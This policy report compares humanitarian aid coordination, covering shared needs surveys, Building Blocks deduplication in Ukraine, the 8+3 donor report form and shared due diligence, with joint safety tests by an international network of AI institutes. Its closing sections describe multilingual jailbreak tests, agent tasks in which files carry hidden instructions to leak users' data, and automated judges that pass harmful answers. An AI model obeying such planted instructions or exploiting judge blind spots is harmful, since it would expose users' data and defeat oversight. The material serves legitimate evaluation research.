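A cluster coordinator's appeal to the common good does not change an agency's incentives to run its own survey, but donors could change them by accepting the shared survey as proof of need and giving no credit for a separate one. The agency would still have a reason to do its own interviews. A team that spends a week interviewing in a village meets the local leaders and learns who can be trusted, and its agency cannot get those contacts from somebody else's report. An outside evaluator of AI models has comparable reasons to run its own tests, since they bring it a reputation and a working relationship with the developer.

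The clusters' neglect of assessments looks easier to fix. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the nutrition cluster set up a group to check that assessment results were credible. This addresses doubt about the quality of the first survey, which is a legitimate reason for repeating it.

Global efforts to reduce duplication had themselves multiplied. Steets and colleagues listed eight needs assessment initiatives then under way, including a rapid assessment form shared by five clusters, a roster of experts and a separate framework for camps. One aid worker who answered their survey complained of such projects "lurking beneath every desk in Geneva", with the same donors paying for the new ones as for the old.

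### From joint visits to joint analysis

In a joint assessment, several agencies use one questionnaire or send one team. By 2010, UN agencies were doing more of these, including in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Myanmar. In Myanmar, clusters helped to design the indicators and questions and then checked the analysis. Some joint assessments went well, but others brought large groups of assessors into a community. Where security was poor, UN staff had to travel with heavy military escorts, and the size of the group could overwhelm or intimidate the people they came to interview. A woman is unlikely to describe an attack by armed men while soldiers wait outside. One joint visit can therefore burden a community more than two small ones and produce worse answers.

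Somalia instead had a permanent unit that specialised in food security and nutrition. It collected data in the field, compared them over several years and put its findings through peer review. Almost all the aid organisations and donors active in Somalia relied on it. This is a single case, but it suggests that agencies will use another body's results if that body is competent and has been there long enough to earn their trust.

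Since then, reformers have put much of their effort into analysing data together. Donors and aid organisations promised joint needs assessments in the Grand Bargain, a 2016 agreement to make aid more efficient. The current method is the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF), which OCHA and the clusters have used since 2020. Its sponsors revised it after an independent review in 2021. Its users combine evidence from different sectors to estimate how many people need help and how severe their needs are. The estimates go into the response plans that donors consult. A guide to the JIAF gives the example of an elderly man who needs health care but also toilets and soap, so that he does not fall ill again. Separate health and sanitation surveys could each include him without showing that these needs are connected.

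According to IASC's *Taking joint needs analysis to new heights*, every country that prepares a response within the UN-coordinated planning cycle uses the framework. Some evidence suggests that the analysis improved early on. *Grand Bargain annual independent report 2020* (Metcalfe-Hough, Fenton and colleagues, 2020) reported that a team drawn from several organisations scored 16 countries' overviews of needs for 2020, and three quarters of them reached the target. But the team scored the quality of the analysis, and a country could do well on that while its families answered as many questionnaires as before, because agencies can base a joint analysis on separate surveys.

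NGOs complained in ICVA's *Collective Humanitarian Planning NGO Position Paper* (2025) that the joint process took so much time and money that it distracted staff from the response itself. They also objected that the separate planning extended beyond OCHA and UNHCR to the UN Development Programme. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *A common approach to understanding needs* proposes extending the JIAF's method to refugees, which would give the two systems a common measure of need without changing UNHCR's mandate.

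Ukraine is the best recent test of a shared survey. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, WFP worked with REACH, a group that collects humanitarian data, on a survey covering several sectors, with first results that June. IASC's *Synthesis of Evaluative Evidence on the Humanitarian Crisis in Ukraine* (2025) calls the survey a key success because many clusters and agencies accepted the same data and used them for planning. That judgment may be generous, since the synthesis draws mainly on UN agencies' evaluations of their own work. The synthesis also found that agencies kept their other data in separate systems with different indicators, so clusters had trouble adding up their members' results.

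The shared survey did not replace the detailed ones, and was not meant to. According to a 2025 independent evaluation of WFP's work in Ukraine, WFP and REACH later ran fuller food assessments in 2022, 2023 and 2024. These did not duplicate the broad survey, because they covered topics it had left out.

Agencies normally prefer to measure hunger through a standard process in which many organisations agree on the result, but the Ukrainian government had other priorities and declined to host it. WFP used its own method instead. The evaluators thought this gave its figures less authority, which left room for other agencies to make their own estimates. Because those agencies kept their estimates confidential, outsiders could not use the duplicated work to check WFP's figures.

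### Databases that worked and databases that did not

If agencies will not give up their own assessments, they can at least record what each is doing. Steets and colleagues found several attempts to do this, with very different results.

| Tool | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter databases, Haiti and the Palestinian territory | Shelter aid | Clusters found duplicated aid and people who had claimed several times |
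| Education database, Uganda | Education aid | The cluster found duplicated aid and absent teachers |
| Project tables, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Planned food projects | The cluster spotted gaps and duplication early |
| "Who does what where" tables, most countries | All sectors, by organisation and place | Good overview, but too coarse for local planning |
| Gaza Response Activity Database | A broad range of aid activity | Very costly to set up, almost impossible to maintain, hard for local groups to use |
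| UNHCR and OCHA records, Uganda | Similar information in two systems | Incompatible, with wasted effort and lost data |

OCHA's "who does what where" tables list which organisation is working in which sector and area. They were useful for seeing large gaps across a country. But a district may have forty villages, so knowing that another organisation does water projects there is little help in deciding where to dig a well. The tables also generally did not show whether a project was under way, planned or still without money, so an unfunded project could make a district look served when nobody was working there. Aid workers asked OCHA to add "when" and "how" to the tables.

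The Gaza database shows the danger of responding by collecting more detail. Dozens of busy organisations must keep every additional field up to date, often for somebody else's benefit. Staff turnover makes this harder. In Myanmar, some coordinators changed every few weeks, and clusters lost information each time.

The shelter and education databases were more detailed than OCHA's tables but covered far less. A shelter official could look up a claim, see that the same person had already received compensation, and refuse to pay again. The official had a specific decision to make, and it depended on one fact in the record. Steets and colleagues did not set out to compare databases, and a handful of cases cannot prove a rule. Still, these cases are a reason to start a shared record of AI tests by listing the tests run on each version of a model, before attempting anything broader.

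### How Building Blocks checks for overlapping aid

Building Blocks is a larger and newer system, and its use in Ukraine is also narrow. Agencies there use it mainly to check whether another agency is already helping a household before they pay. WFP first tried the system in 2017, in Pakistan and then in Jordan, where 10,000 Syrian refugees in one camp bought food from digital accounts after an iris scan.

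The risk of paying the same person twice was high there. More than 600 organisations were active in the country at one point, according to UN Innovation Network's *How the Building Blocks blockchain network is transforming humanitarian aid* (2026), a promotional account. Many gave multi-purpose cash, which people can spend as they like, and many people registered online with several organisations. The Estonian Refugee Council was running a system to check for duplicates by March 2022. Building Blocks followed in May, on the recommendation of the Cash Working Group, where agencies coordinate cash aid.

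Suppose a woman living alone registers with two charities. The group's recommended payment in 2022 was 2,220 hryvnias per person per month, usually for three months, so she is due 6,660 hryvnias. The first charity uploads its list of intended payments. Building Blocks compares the list with its existing records and finds no match for her, so the charity tells its bank to pay. When the second charity uploads its list, the system flags her entry as an overlap, and the charity decides what to do about it. It can take her off its list and spend the money on someone else.

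The charities can do this without exchanging names. Before a record enters the shared system, software hashes the personal data, which means turning it into a code by a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. The same input always gives the same code, so two charities that register the same woman under the same number produce matching codes. Hashing alone does not make her anonymous. A Ukrainian tax number, for example, has ten digits, so anyone who had the codes and knew the method could hash all ten billion possible numbers and find hers, unless the system also mixed in a secret value.

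How much members can see depends on what they use Building Blocks for. To check for overlap, a member needs to know whether a person already receives aid, how much, and for what period. Where people also spend their aid through the system, as refugees do in Jordan and Bangladesh, members can see much more. In the UN Innovation Network's example, an agency puts $50 into a refugee's account, the refugee spends $10 in a local shop, and every member that serves the refugee can see both transactions. The network also describes the entries as impossible to alter, which helps auditors but is a problem for a recipient who wants her data removed.

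The records are stored on a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations can hold copies of, so no single one controls it. Full members own and govern the network equally. In Ukraine, however, WFP offered Building Blocks as a free service because time was short, and the participating charities depended on WFP to run it.

Tonea and Palacios (2022) interviewed 33 people for *Registration, Targeting and Deduplication*, a study for the CALP Network, which promotes good practice in cash aid. Some complained that agencies had tried to impose their own systems on everyone else. Others said that nobody had properly documented why the group chose Building Blocks, and that some agencies stayed out for that reason. International NGOs subject to European data protection law were also wary of UN systems. Even so, the group agreed on a common system within months, when doing so had taken several years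 in other crises. Tonea and Palacios recommended systems that encrypt data before sharing them, because agencies can then compare lists without first negotiating data-sharing agreements.

### What the savings figures measure

WFP's *Building Blocks Ukraine Unintended Assistance Overlap Prevention Report* (2022) gives the most detailed figures. Between May and August 2022, 18 organisations checked payments worth 10.5 billion hryvnias ($337 million) to about 1.1 million households for overlap. They stopped overlapping payments worth 1.2 billion hryvnias ($35 million) to 78,623 households, about 12% of the value in hryvnias and 7% of the households. The money saved was enough to give about 185,000 more people a three-month payment each.

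Some organisations had entered one month's payment instead of three, and others had uploaded the same file twice, which made the system appear to have prevented more overlap than it had. To correct the calculation, WFP checked 1.7 million records row by row, sent each organisation a list of possible errors, and excluded cases in which an organisation had overlapped only with itself. A shared database needs this kind of cleaning, and funding for it, before anyone can trust its totals.

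Later estimates are larger. Ukraine Cash Working Group's *Ukraine CWG Data Management* (2025) estimates that all the checking systems together had prevented $207 million in duplicate multi-purpose cash aid by the end of 2024, with 63 organisations enrolled. The UN Innovation Network credits Building Blocks alone with preventing $270 million in duplicate aid up to 2025 and counts more than 80 partners, including some that give food aid. The two totals cover different periods and kinds of aid, so the gap need not be an error. But both come from organisations with an interest in the system's success.

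All these figures count payments that agencies stopped, but a stopped payment is not always a saving. Charities upload their lists before they pay, and Tonea and Palacios heard of people who appeared in the system for months without receiving anything. If the first charity is slow or runs out of money, the woman in the example gets nothing, because the second has already turned her away. The system would record 6,660 hryvnias of duplication prevented, even though it had helped to leave her without aid. Tonea and Palacios wanted agencies to have a procedure for such complaints.

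The system could also miss real duplication. Agencies checked only heads of household, although every adult in a Ukrainian family has a separate tax number. A husband and wife could each register as head of household with a different charity, and both be paid. Tonea and Palacios recommended checking every adult.

Both problems stemmed from a disagreement about whether a duplicate meant a second registration or a second payment. Programmes also differed in length and value, so a family that had accepted one small payment might lose its chance of three larger ones elsewhere. Tonea and Palacios advised comparing only programmes with the same amount, frequency and duration. The Cash Working Group approved standard procedures for its checks in October 2024, more than two years after the checks began.

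No independent evaluation devoted to Building Blocks appears to exist. Tonea and Palacios could find none in August 2022, although WFP was already using the system at scale in Jordan and Bangladesh. The closest is the 2025 evaluation of WFP's work in Ukraine, which called Building Blocks a good solution for multi-purpose cash. The passage giving that verdict does not recalculate the savings, and the evaluation focused more on the aid that the system did not cover.

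A lot of aid in Ukraine overlapped. Building Blocks did not check multi-purpose cash against sectoral cash, which is given for a particular need such as food, and the forums responsible for the two kinds coordinated poorly. Two large newcomers, Global Empowerment Mission and World Central Kitchen, were handing out food in places that the World Food Programme (WFP) also served. Some families near the front line left part of their food uncollected, although WFP had sometimes deliberately given double rations in case fighting cut people off. Agencies also did not check their lists against payments from the Ukrainian government, which provided over two thirds of all crisis aid by one informant's estimate.

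An agency could also unintentionally move its aid outside the system's checks. WFP did this in 2023 when it replaced some of its multi-purpose cash with sectoral cash for food, partly because of a dispute with other agencies over how much to pay people. IASC noted that the change affected checks for duplication. Agencies began to address the problem in 2024 by extending the checks to five kinds of sectoral cash and vouchers, using Building Blocks and a second system called RAIS+. The Cash Working Group estimates that these checks have saved a further $23 million.

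## One report form for many aid donors

Donors ask aid agencies for information, much as agencies ask families for it. A government that pays for a clinic wants to know how many people the clinic treated, what went wrong and how the money was spent. Each donor tends to have its own report form and deadlines.

The Grand Bargain was partly an attempt to reduce this burden. The 15 largest donors and 15 largest aid organisations negotiated it in 2016, after a UN panel examined the gap between humanitarian needs and funding. Both sides made promises in ten areas, including cash aid, support for local organisations and joint needs assessments. One was to "simplify and harmonize reporting requirements" by the end of 2018. The agreement now has 71 signatories, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *2026 Grand Bargain Report Terms of Reference*, and each is responsible for keeping its own promises.

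### What made reporting costly

*Harmonizing Donor Reporting* (Gaston 2017), a study commissioned by the German foreign ministry, looked at where the reporting work came from. It examined reports by six aid organisations in Lebanon and the Philippines and drew on interviews with more than 60 people. Three of the four organisations in Lebanon had produced 45 to 65 reports in a year for 10 to 12 donors. The study also cited a finding by ICVA, the NGO network, that NGOs submit a report every 24 hours, but the original wording, quoted in *Harmonizing Reporting Pilot* (Gaus 2018), shows that this was one organisation's estimate for its work in six countries.

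Gaston found that copying the same facts from one report into another added relatively little work, though aid workers often complained about it. Most of the NGO projects had a single donor, so there was not much to copy. UN staff copied more but said it took little time. Differences between donors' requirements created more work. An organisation might have to track one project by its own measures, the donor's and the cluster's, then retrain staff and adjust its systems whenever a form changed. The Norwegian Refugee Council estimated that one donor's new budget form could take 325 hours of work at headquarters, before any training in the field.

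The Council also estimated that it would save 90,000 hours a year if its nine largest donors agreed on common rules. Gaston attributes about 50,000 of those hours to common budgeting, accounting and procurement, 29,000 to a shared definition of support costs, and 11,000 to a common financial form. The form donors later tried covers only the narrative part of a report, where an organisation describes its work in words, so it would produce none of these savings.

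Much of the work of informing donors fell outside formal reports, because donors also telephoned for updates, asked for extra documents and visited sites. UNHCR's office in Lebanon received 150 site visits in 2015, and staff said that a donor's visit could take up a week of their time. But one donor told Gaston that frequent reports from the Syria crisis had helped it explain the need for more money, and that it had then been able to give more than ever before.

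### From 21 templates to eight questions

Gaston compared four remedies and preferred a common set of questions. A single report per country for all donors would have saved the most time, because a report tailored to one donor took UN staff almost as long as a report on the whole country. But donors wanted to trace their own money and were increasingly asking for tailored reports. Common indicators had already worked poorly in the clusters. They were too general to show what a project had achieved, and they led donors to ask further questions. A shared website would have taken years and not removed the differences between donors.

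Gaston sorted the contents of 21 report templates from 19 donors into 30 categories to find the most common ones. Nearly every donor asked about overall results, while fewer than half asked about value for money or the environment. The first version of the form had ten standard questions and up to three optional ones, and donors could have kept an average of 77% of their existing questions. Gaston's employer, the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, then cut the standard questions to eight. Donors could add up to three more from a list of six, so the form became known as "8+3".

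| Core questions (at most eight) | Optional questions (at most three) |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | Value for money |
| Changes to the original plan | Publicity for the donor's support |
| Results against targets | Coordination with others |
| People affected, by sex and age | Partner organisations |
| Participation of affected people, and accountability to them | Activities so far |
| Risks | Environment |
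| Exit strategy and lasting results | |
| Lessons learned | |

Coordination had been a standard question in the first version and became optional in the final one.

A donor can ask a single question from the list and still comply. It also decides how long the answers should be and how often it wants a report. This freedom made the form easier for donors to accept, but it didn't address one of the main causes of the reporting burden.

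### The pilot in Iraq, Myanmar and Somalia

Donors tried the form in three countries from June 2017 to May 2019. At the start, seven governments and four UN agencies agreed to issue it to organisations they funded, and 24 organisations agreed to use it for their reports. Some UN agencies did both, since they receive money from governments and pass part of it on.

The final review, *Harmonizing Reporting Pilot* (Gaus, 2019), drew on more than 70 interviews, comments attached to 207 reports, and a survey that 11 of the 13 active donors answered. Nine of the 11 were positive about the form and two were neutral. Six donors thought the reports they received had improved, and none thought they had got worse. All but one of the users Gaus interviewed preferred the new form to the one it replaced, and the exception was using the new form for the first time. Users particularly liked the plain wording,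 which helped local staff who had to write in a second language.

This is good evidence that 8+3 was better written than the forms before it. The evidence that donors should share a form is much weaker, because only 17 of the 207 sets of comments came from organisations that had received 8+3 from more than one donor, and most of the others knew it only as one donor's new form.

Nobody measured the hours saved, but halfway through the pilot 30% of users said a report took less time than before, 46% said it took the same time and 24% said it took more. Gaus later called these figures only indicative. There was no benchmark for how long a report should take, and users' answers ranged from eight hours to two or three weeks. Some of the savings came from avoiding translation rather than from the common questions, because Germany and Italy had begun accepting reports in English.

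The participants were volunteers. GPPi designed the form, advised the pilot and then reviewed it, and Gaus acknowledged that the review was not independent. The organisations commented on the form at the end of reports to their donors, which may have discouraged criticism.

Donors could choose which countries and projects to include, and some used the 8+3 form very little. Britain issued it only in Myanmar, and Canada and Switzerland issued it only in Iraq. One donor signed up but never followed through. Another found the form straightforward but would not commit to it further unless larger donors did too. Waiting is reasonable for a single donor, because it has to change its own procedures while most of the benefit goes to the organisations it funds, but if every donor waits for the others, none will expand its use of the form.

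A common form can even add work. Halfway through the pilot, Gaus described two cases in which UN agencies already sent one consolidated report to all their donors, but a participating donor asked for an 8+3 report as well, and the agencies objected. Some international NGOs passed the new form on to the local organisations they funded, while others kept using their own forms.

### An illustration with six donors

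In an example with invented numbers, a health charity has six donors, each paying for a different clinic. Each donor wants a quarterly report and asks 12 questions in its own words. One wants the number of vaccinated children under five, another wants all patients listed by sex and age, and a third wants progress against targets. The table shows what happens if all six adopt the 8+3 template and ask all 11 questions it allows, and what happens if they ask for reports half as often.

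| Arrangement | Reports a year | Answers a year | Different questions to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six forms, every three months | 24 | 288 | Up to 72 |
| 8+3, every three months | 24 | 264 | At most 14 |
| Six forms, every six months | 12 | 144 | Up to 72 |
| 8+3, every six months | 12 | 132 | At most 14 |

With the common form, a new employee could manage with one training session instead of six, but the charity writes only 8% fewer answers. Reporting less often halves the writing even if every donor keeps its own form. Even with the common form, the charity might have to keep counting vaccinations in several ways, because the 8+3 question on results refers to the targets in each project's proposal.

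A donor can ask for fewer reports without anyone else's agreement. The American government's disaster office, which was not in the pilot, halved the number of reports it received by moving from quarterly to six-monthly reporting. Where an AI developer reports to several governments, any one of them could likewise reduce the developer's total number of reports by asking for them less often.

Other donors find this harder. One official told Gaus that members of parliament wanted quick answers, which an end-of-year report could not provide. Donors also ask for more when they consider a project risky, and frequent reports can make them willing to fund work they would otherwise avoid. Aid organisations also create extra work themselves. Some attach documents nobody requested, hoping to prevent further questions, and many send even a short monthly update through several departments for approval.

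### Adoption since the pilot

By the end of the pilot, France, UNHCR and OCHA had decided to use the form worldwide, and the US State Department's refugee bureau had adopted a slightly altered version. IASC's *Harmonised and simplified narrative reporting* (March 2021) listed 15 signatories. Thirteen were using or introducing the form, including Britain, Germany, the US government and WFP. The European Commission's humanitarian department and Luxembourg were still considering or testing it. Norway, Sweden, UNICEF and the International Labour Organization had all been donors in the pilot but were not on the list. The count also doesn't distinguish donors that use the form for a few projects from those that use it for everything.

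Later figures on how many donors use 8+3 are harder to find, partly because the signatories have simplified their annual self-reports to save some work. Development Initiatives (2024), which led the revision, proposed dropping the indicators for commitments outside the agreement's current focus. In 2024 the signatories reported on funding, local organisations, participation, risk-sharing, gender and the agreements of smaller negotiating groups, according to the Grand Bargain Secretariat's *Highlights of the 2024 Grand Bargain Self-Reporting Cycle*. Report forms had no separate heading.

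After the funding cuts of 2025, some signatories renewed the promise in the Grand Bargain's *Joint Statement on Efficiency Measures in Response to the Humanitarian Funding Crisis* (2025). Aid organisations promised to use 8+3 consistently, and donors promised to adopt simplified forms such as 8+3 widely, "where relevant". By 22 July the statement had 20 endorsers, including eight governments but not the United States or the European Union. Many donors had probably still not adopted the form, since donors were still promising to do so six years after a successful pilot.

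The current phase of the Grand Bargain ends in 2026. Guidorzi reported in *The Grand Bargain Annual Meeting* that most signatories wanted the agreement to continue with significant changes. Scott (2026) calls the agreement's overall progress "real but fragile" in *Grand Bargain 10 Years on*, a paper for Oxfam. That also seems a fair description of the common report form.

### Shared background checks in Ukraine

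Signatories of the 2025 statement also promised to rely more on one another's background checks, which aid workers call due diligence. Before a funder gives money to a local charity, it checks whether the charity is legally registered, keeps proper accounts and protects people from abuse by its staff. A Ukrainian charity with six funders may go through six such checks. The funders could all use one questionnaire, or they could keep their own and accept checks others had already made. The second option, which aid workers call "passporting", is a form of mutual recognition.

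*Due Diligence Harmonisation in Ukraine* (2025), by the accounting firm BDO, compared the due diligence checks of 26 NGOs against a list of 57 topics. The NGOs, 18 international and 8 Ukrainian, pass grants on to other organisations, so the comparison does not cover governments' own checks. Only legal registration, a safeguarding policy and financial policies appeared in all 26 sets of checks. Another 20 topics appeared in at least 80% of them.

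BDO added another 23 topics that appeared in 50% to 79% of the checks, and concluded that funders consistently asked about 80% of the list. This overstates how much funders agree, because BDO included topics that were missing from up to half the checks and counted partial mentions as matches.

International and Ukrainian funders differed most on money and on the people in charge.

| Topic | International NGOs that covered it | Ukrainian NGOs that covered it |
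|---|---|---|
| Policies against corruption | 94% | 100% |
| Independently audited accounts | 100% | 75% |
| Compliance with local and national law | 94% | 38% |
| Limits on cash payments | 78% | 13% |
| Criminal background of managers | 67% | 13% |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Several international NGOs told BDO that they checked managers separately, often every year, so the main questionnaire did not have to cover them.

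When BDO surveyed NGOs in Ukraine, 52% said their own donors' requirements were the biggest obstacle to simpler checks. But the donors BDO spoke to were often unaware of efforts to simplify the checks, and might have been willing to leave the responsibility with the NGOs. BDO interviewed only two institutional donors, so this is weak evidence, but some NGOs may be following rules that nobody has asked the donors to relax. Other donors would find it harder to relax their rules, because they answer to their own parliaments and have national priorities. Britain, for example, gives particular attention to safeguarding.

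The NGOs' own procedures were also an obstacle. Only four of the 26 sets of checks included a question about whether the charity had already passed somebody else's, so most funders had no routine way of finding out. Few had written rules on when staff could rely on another organisation's work, and employees feared being blamed if that work proved wrong. Collecting the full set of documents was also difficult. One office in Ukraine left out its financial questionnaire, and BDO learned of this only in a discussion with headquarters. An AI institute that wanted to rely on another's test would need written rules on when to do so, and would need to know that it had received the complete results.

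BDO recommended starting with small groups that already trust one another. In Alliance2015, a network of seven European NGOs, 35 of the 57 topics appeared in at least 80% of the checks, and 16 appeared in all of them. Part of this improvement comes from comparing fewer funders. If each funder independently had a 90% chance of covering a topic, all seven would cover it 48% of the time, but all 26 would cover it only 6% of the time. The members had not yet tried out their procedure for accepting one another's checks when BDO reported.

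The present arrangement burdens small charities heavily. Only 38% of the Ukrainian NGOs in BDO's survey thought the checks were proportionate to their size, and some charities adopted policies they could not carry out, just to pass. International certificates could replace some of the checks, but many local charities cannot afford them. BDO suggested a short core check before the first payment, with extra questions only for the risks of a particular project. Funders could then wait until the money had arrived before advising the charity on how to improve.

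## The international network of AI institutes and its joint tests

A Ukrainian funder can accept another funder's background check only if both looked for roughly the same things. AI institutes have the same problem with one another's tests, and the Network has spent most of its effort on solving it. Its members have tested models together three times and written guidance on how to run a test, but they have not agreed on who should test what.

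### From Seoul to San Diego

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which governments issued at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Its ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November. Its mission statement lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members called the Network a forum. They wanted common practices for testing and said that this work "may include" joint tests and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate", so they did not promise to share any results.

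The directors met again in Vancouver in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of every member except Kenya. The Network published two papers for the meeting: the results of its third joint test and a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on the risks of AI-generated content.

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus on measurement reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Testing had been one of the Network's four areas from the start, so its aims changed less than its name. However, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for joint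 testing exercises up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025.

Britain's role as coordinator is modest. The British government said it would help to shape the Network's efforts, and the interim director of its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spoke of supporting partners. In its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, UK AISI took on one specific task, leading the writing of more detailed guidance that year. None of these descriptions gives Britain the power to tell another member which model to test, demand its results or settle a dispute.

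Britain's role is more like that of OCHA, the UN's aid coordination office, than that of a cluster's lead agency. It can bring members together and draft documents, but it has no duty to run a test that nobody else will. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, OCHA had a superior willing to act on its findings. Britain has no such superior, because the institutes answer to ten separate governments or, in the European case, to the Commission, and nobody has authority over them all.

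### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Leads | Other members known to have run tests | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | None | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| Second, to February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages, Britain for cyber security | Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, for languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber security |
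| Third, July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and leaks, Britain for cyber security | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Two unnamed models in each half | AI agents |

In the small pilot, each of the three leads tested Meta's open-weight model Llama on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). The American institute ran a general knowledge benchmark in 14 languages and found that Llama did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to Adan and colleagues, other members contributed "input", but the pilot report does not name them.

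All the models named in the table are open-weight, so the institutes could test them without asking a developer. This made cooperation much easier, but it also meant the exercises gave members no practice with the hard parts of a pre-release test, such as negotiating access, keeping a developer's secrets and finishing before a launch date.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

In the second exercise, the members mainly wanted to find a common way to test safeguards in many languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on languages. Members started with English prompts, the text a user types into a model. Some were requests for private information or for help with violent crime, non-violent crime or breaking copyright, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Members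 translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, usually by machine first, and native speakers checked the results.

Singapore then ran the prompts on both models in all ten languages, using its own free testing software, Moonshot. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not. Staff at the institutes marked the same answers by hand, with each institute covering one to three languages.

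Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though no language fell more than about 10 to 15% below English. The models were worst at resisting attempts to trick them. In Japan's own tests, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

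The automated judge was not reliable enough for the institutes to cut back on human markers. It disagreed with them more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The disagreements often involved responses in which a model gave a warning and then provided harmful details anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this as factual, while the human marker thought it encouraged the user.

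Even these rates understate the problem. On one set of prompts, the Japanese team compared the judge's marks with its own for 800 answers, 400 from each model. The judge had passed 59 (53%) of the 111 answers that the team found unacceptable. Because most answers were harmless, the two still agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in about 93% of cases. The judge never rejected an answer that the team accepted, so a tester could have trusted its rejections but not its approvals. The human markers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have increased agreement.

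### Agents that commit fraud or leak secrets

In the third exercise, the members moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Network's largest exercise to date.

In the half that Singapore led, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. The agents used simulated tools, such as an email account, so that mistakes would harm nobody. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. In a third group, an innocent request could easily go wrong. For example, a user might ask the agent to post several messages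 from a file without noticing that one contained a password.

One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the other passed 23%. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. A failure was not always dangerous, because an agent could fail a harmless task if it could not work a tool. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks broke down during execution.

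Poor ability could also make an agent look safer. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English when the user's own request was harmless. A government that saw only the pass rate would have wrongly concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi answers, thought the agents resisted better only because they were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

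Learning from the previous exercise, the members used two automated judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the human markers' main sheet. The judges still did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Agents' actions are harder to assess than a single answer, because an agent may begin a harmful task and then stop to ask a question. Human markers counted that as a failure, but a judge sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

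### Hacking puzzles

The British half of the third exercise was about how to test agents' hacking skills. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open-weight models 119 puzzles from two benchmarks, Intercode and the much harder Cybench, and ran each puzzle ten times. They first agreed on a common set-up, then varied one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

The choice of benchmark mattered most, and most other settings made little difference. Taking away one of the agents' tools or changing their instructions had no significant effect. Letting agents process 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per puzzle instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the British institute's later warning about low-budget cyber tests suggests that it does not.

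The institutes also found faults in the tests themselves. They found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a broken connection, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Institutes that shared this copy of the benchmark would all get the same false failures.

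The report's closing summary also mistakenly swaps the results for two models. The detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse when the institutes made its output more random and that Model F did not.

### Whether two institutes would get the same result

Before one institute can rely on another's test, it needs to know whether it would have got the same result itself. The joint tests provide little evidence on this. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's tests in Japanese and Mandarin, using the same settings on slightly different computing systems, which was a good way to find out. But neither the main findings nor the two countries' own sections of the report compare their scores with Singapore's.

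The third exercise was designed to explore more settings rather than to check results. France used a different model and rewrote the judge's instructions, while South Korea varied the randomness and size of the models. In the cyber tests, the institutes combined their runs in a single statistical analysis that did not include the testing institute as a variable. Dividing the work this way was efficient, but the analysis could not show whether, for example, Australia's scores were consistently lower than Britain's.

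There is better evidence on how human markers differed, because Vij and colleagues recorded the reasons:

- French and English markers saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The French marker thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, and the English marker did not.
- When a model repeated a password by accident, the Mandarin marker counted the attack as a success and the English marker counted it as a failure.
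- The Canadian team judged requests in Cantonese by Canadian law, under which T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. A prompt meant to test copyright infringement therefore no longer tested anything.
- Four South Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one reviewer sometimes gave a different mark the second time.

When an answer in another language got a different mark from its English counterpart, the model had answered differently more than 80% of the time. Still, an institute that received only a score from abroad could not tell whether a difference came from the model, the law or the marker. To find out, it would need the marking guide and at least a sample of the answers.

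### What the members agreed in 2026

The members set out eight points of agreement in a short document in February 2026. They said evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, choose settings that suit that purpose and check their results for faults. Evaluators should report each evaluation separately, explain the method well enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are and put the main findings in plain language. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

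These are sensible rules, and few evaluators would object to them. The harder matters are among the five open questions:

- whether a test should always start from a theory of how the model could cause harm
- what to test first when money and time are short
- what information to share and what to keep secret
- how flexible a common report template should be
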